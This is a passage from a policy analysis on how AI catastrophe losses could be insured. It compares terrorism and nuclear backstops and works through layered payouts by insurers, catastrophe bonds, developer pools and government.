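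The table applies the rules to two hypothetical attacks. The affected insurers collect $40 billion of eligible premiums in the first and $150 billion in the second, and each insurer loses more than its deductible.

| | $20 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $8.0bn | $30.0bn |
| Insurers' 20% share of the rest | $2.4bn | $14.0bn |
| Treasury pays | $9.6bn | $56.0bn |
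| Treasury must recover | $13.4bn | $20.6bn |
| Final result for the Treasury | $3.8bn gain | $35.4bn cost |

Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy. That is only partly true for the smaller attack, because insurers receive free standby cover but their customers later repay the Treasury more than it paid out. The subsidy is substantial for the larger attack.

Private capital returned to terrorism insurance, but with federal support. Between 60% and 80% of the market now has terrorism cover, depending on the measure, and insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. Insurers sell about a quarter of stand-alone terrorism policies outside the federal programme, without its help. Yet the Congressional Research Service sees little progress towards a lasting private solution, and GAO expects that ending the programme could seriously disrupt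 the market. No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack under the programme, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Congress has extended the federal terrorism insurance backstop four times. Both chambers passed bills in 2026 to continue it until 2034, but the versions differ (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). House leaders scheduled a vote for the second week of December, according to Newsroom America.

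Few AI catastrophes would qualify for this money. The failure of the hospitals' triage assistant was not terrorism, and neither is an ordinary criminal's cyberattack. FDD, a Washington think tank, told the Treasury in May that even cyber risk needs a separate federal reinsurance programme, with its own loss trigger, retention and cap (FDD, 2026).

Under the terrorism scheme, the Treasury shares only losses that insurers cover. Many policies exclude nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, the kinds most likely to cause enormous losses, and the scheme leaves out life and health insurance. If an AI scheme copied these terms while insurers kept their AI exclusions, it would have little to reimburse. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to make insurers offer AI cover, as they did for terrorism.

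### Terrorism: Britain's Pool Re

Pool Re charges its member insurers premiums in advance and uses part of the money to buy protection. Members bear the first losses, Pool Re and its private reinsurers pay the next part, and the government guarantees the rest. In 2018 the scheme expanded to cover physical damage from cyber terrorism, and CSIS cites this change as a precedent for adapting a backstop to a digital risk.

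Of the three schemes, Pool Re has most clearly brought back private capital, through its private reinsurance and its bonds. One likely reason is that Pool Re is a single large buyer with premiums from across the market, whereas an American reinsurer has to deal with many separate insurers.

| | Price-Anderson | TRIA | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in advance | About $1.5 million a year per site, for the first layer only | Nothing to the government | Members' premiums |
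| Who shares the larger losses | All reactor owners | Insurers and later their customers | Pool Re and its reinsurers |
| Who decides | Courts, then Congress above the cap | The Treasury Secretary | The British Treasury |
| Private capital | Stayed, but has not grown in real terms | Returned beneath the backstop | Returned as reinsurance and bonds |

### Where the AI figures come from

Trout and colleagues describe insurance for nuclear power with a first layer of $500 million and an industry layer of about $13 billion. CSIS mistakenly writes that they sketch an AI programme with about $500 million from private insurers and an industry pool "in the low tens of billions". Trout and colleagues use "low tens of billions" for the size of AI catastrophe that would strain private markets without exceeding their capacity. They also draw a tower of layers for AI, but label its proportions illustrative.

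The $13 billion figure is also out of date. In 2018, the scheme's 102 reactors could each owe up to $121.3 million (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Adding $450 million from insurers brought the total to $12.8 billion. Neither figure measures how much AI developers could pay or how much damage they might do.

### What the AI proposals would change

Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurers to provide most of the private cover, so much of it would come from the developers' mutual they recommend. They give catastrophe bonds a supporting role, noting that the bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. They would also consider making one party legally responsible for each kind of catastrophe, as nuclear law does with reactor owners. In the hospital example, patients would then claim against the developer alone, which would end the argument over who was at fault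 but give hospitals less reason to check the assistant's work.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop that Congress would prepare now and put into effect in stages, starting with an incident database and a national map of what AI exclusions leave uninsured. The law would define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS wants to avoid a repeat of the Merck case, which settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it.

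The proposal is less clear about who pays, because CSIS calls it both "TRIA-style" and "Price-Anderson-style." Under TRIA's rules, a business that had never used AI could pay a surcharge on its insurance because a developer's model failed, whereas under Price-Anderson's rules for the nuclear industry, other developers would pay. CSIS prefers the Price-Anderson model in its main recommendation. That is the better choice because developers can act to reduce the risk.

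CSIS also warns that the nuclear model is hard to copy. About a hundred reactors are at known sites under one regulator, while AI is used in millions of business processes. This difference is a serious problem for a scheme that covers every user of AI, but much less so for one that covers only a handful of frontier developers.

The compulsory government programme that Trout designed, with fees based on an expert survey, would skip the private layers and indemnify developers against uninsurable harm. The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, a matching rule in which a project's total funding is

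(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project receives nothing extra. The rule thus favours research that several developers find useful. With so few contributors, though, developers could agree to back one another's favourite projects and split the public money.

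Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the other developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. The model is the American system of guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a failed competitor. Suppose a developer owes victims $30 billion and can pay only $10 billion. The other four divide the remaining $20 billion according to their risk scores:

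| Developer | Risk score | Pays | Pays if A halves its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $8bn | $5.0bn |
| B | 30 | $6bn | $7.5bn |
| C | 20 | $4bn | $5.0bn |
| D | 10 | $2bn | $2.5bn |

Each developer would gain by lowering its own score and by pressing the others to avoid a catastrophe. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits and share safety tools, and proposes exempting such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. But the suggested inputs for the score are computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size, so a careful large firm would pay more than a reckless small one.

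It is also hard to decide when the other developers should start paying. Friedman would normally make the responsible developer exhaust its own money first, to give it a strong incentive to take care. But its bankruptcy could interrupt safety work or transfer its models to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers having the other developers start paying at a fixed threshold, with their payments treated as loans. The scheme depends on courts holding developers liable.

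### A $100 billion loss, layer by layer

The example programme covers court awards against a developer after a defined AI catastrophe. For simplicity, it leaves out the developer's own retention. Insurers pay the first $0.5 billion, a bond pays the next $1 billion, a pool of developers pays the next $20 billion and the government pays the rest. The amounts are invented, although the insurers' amount matches the nuclear scheme and the bond amount matches the earlier estimate of what bond investors might provide for AI.

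| Court awards | Insurers | Bond | Developers' pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | – | – |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | $8.5bn | – |
| $30bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | $20bn | $8.5bn |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | $20bn | $78.5bn |
| $1,000bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | $20bn | $978.5bn |

The bond matters most for losses of a few billion dollars. The next table shows bonds of different sizes, each with a $20 billion pool above it.

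| Size of the bond | Pool pays after a $10bn loss | Government pays after a $100bn loss |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $9.5bn | $79.5bn |
| $0.1bn | $9.4bn | $79.4bn |
| $1bn | $8.5bn | $78.5bn |
| $5bn | $4.5bn | $74.5bn |

Reti and Weil hope the market will support a bond of up to $5 billion within years. A $5 billion bond would cut what the pool has to pay by more than half after a $10 billion loss, but it would save the government only about 6% after a $100 billion loss.

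The pool is the weakest part of this programme. Five developers would owe $4 billion each after an event that could drive away their customers and make their share prices collapse. Alphabet could probably pay, but a startup might not be able to. If the pool copied the nuclear scheme's yearly limit, it would collect $3.1 billion in the first year, about 16% of its $20 billion total. The bond's $1 billion would then make up more than a fifth of the private money available that year, provided the bond could pay out without waiting for the courts.

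A pool that collected contributions before a loss would be safer. At $400 million a year from each developer, it would hold $2 billion after one year and take ten years to reach $20 billion. A catastrophe bond would be most valuable in the early years, and the pool could buy less of this cover as its fund grew.

The bond could also sit at the top of the pool, between $20.5 billion and $21.5 billion. The government would still pay $78.5 billion after a $100 billion loss, but the bond would be poor value. Suppose awards exceed $0.5 billion in 2% of years, and a loss twice as large is half as likely. The table's figures include the 9.7 percentage points that investors might charge for capital and uncertainty, but no charge for a fall in share prices at the same time as the loss.

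| Position of the $1 billion bond | Expected loss | Yearly cost | Average yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn to $1.5bn | 1.10% | $108 million | $11 million |
| $20.5bn to $21.5bn | 0.05% | $97 million | $0.5 million |

The pool should therefore use bonds for the lower layer, even if investors would charge somewhat less for the safer bond.

### The case against a government backstop

Critics of Price-Anderson call it an unjustified subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. A free government backstop for AI losses would invite the same criticism, since developers would keep the profits from their models while the public paid for most of the worst losses.

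A fee could remove the subsidy. Trout and colleagues say Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue. At the odds used above, and with a limit of $100 billion, the government's layer would cost it an average of $15 million a year. Bond investors charging 9.7 percentage points a year would want about $7.6 billion annually for the same $78.5 billion of cover, because they would have to set aside the full amount. This gap is the best economic argument for a public top layer.

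However, a fair fee would do little to make developers careful. If five developers split a $15 million annual fee equally, each would pay $3 million, and one that halved its risk would save $1.5 million a year. If the true odds were ten times higher, the fee should be ten times higher too, but nobody has the data to tell whether they are. Conditions attached to the government's promise would probably influence developers more than the fee would. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government demand security measures and transparency. The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, and it can also fine them for breaking safety rules.

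A government backstop weakens the incentive to take care more for wealthy developers than for small ones. A public promise to cover losses above $21.5 billion changes little for a startup worth $10 billion, which would be bankrupt well before losses reached that level. Alphabet might actually have to pay $100 billion, so a cap on liability would spare it a large potential expense. A better law would let the government compensate victims immediately and then recover what it could from a developer able to pay.

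The danger of acting too early is harder to answer. CSIS itself warns against authorising a backstop "in the dark", before anyone has collected loss data. Developers, lenders and insurers would act on the promise of a backstop long before it paid, so CSIS is too generous when it argues that one which never pays would cost nothing. Temporary schemes also tend to last. Congress created TRIA for three years and may soon extend it to its thirty-second year, while Price-Anderson can cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

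Supporters of a government backstop have one strong reply, which is that governments will probably pay anyway. The US government stepped in after September 11, as Japan's did after Fukushima. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly refuse in advance to help after a disaster. Developers already benefit from that unspoken promise without paying a fee or accepting conditions. But an unplanned rescue might help victims and still let the developer fail, and that possibility gives its shareholders some reason to be careful. A planned backstop improves on this only if it protects victims first and leaves shareholders exposed to losses.

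Congress could reduce the risk of a permanent subsidy by writing the government's withdrawal into the original law. It did something similar for terrorism insurance in 2015, when it raised the loss needed to trigger payments from $100 million to $200 million and cut the federal share from 85% to 80% in steps. An AI law could start the public layer at $21.5 billion and raise that threshold each year as the developers' pool grew.
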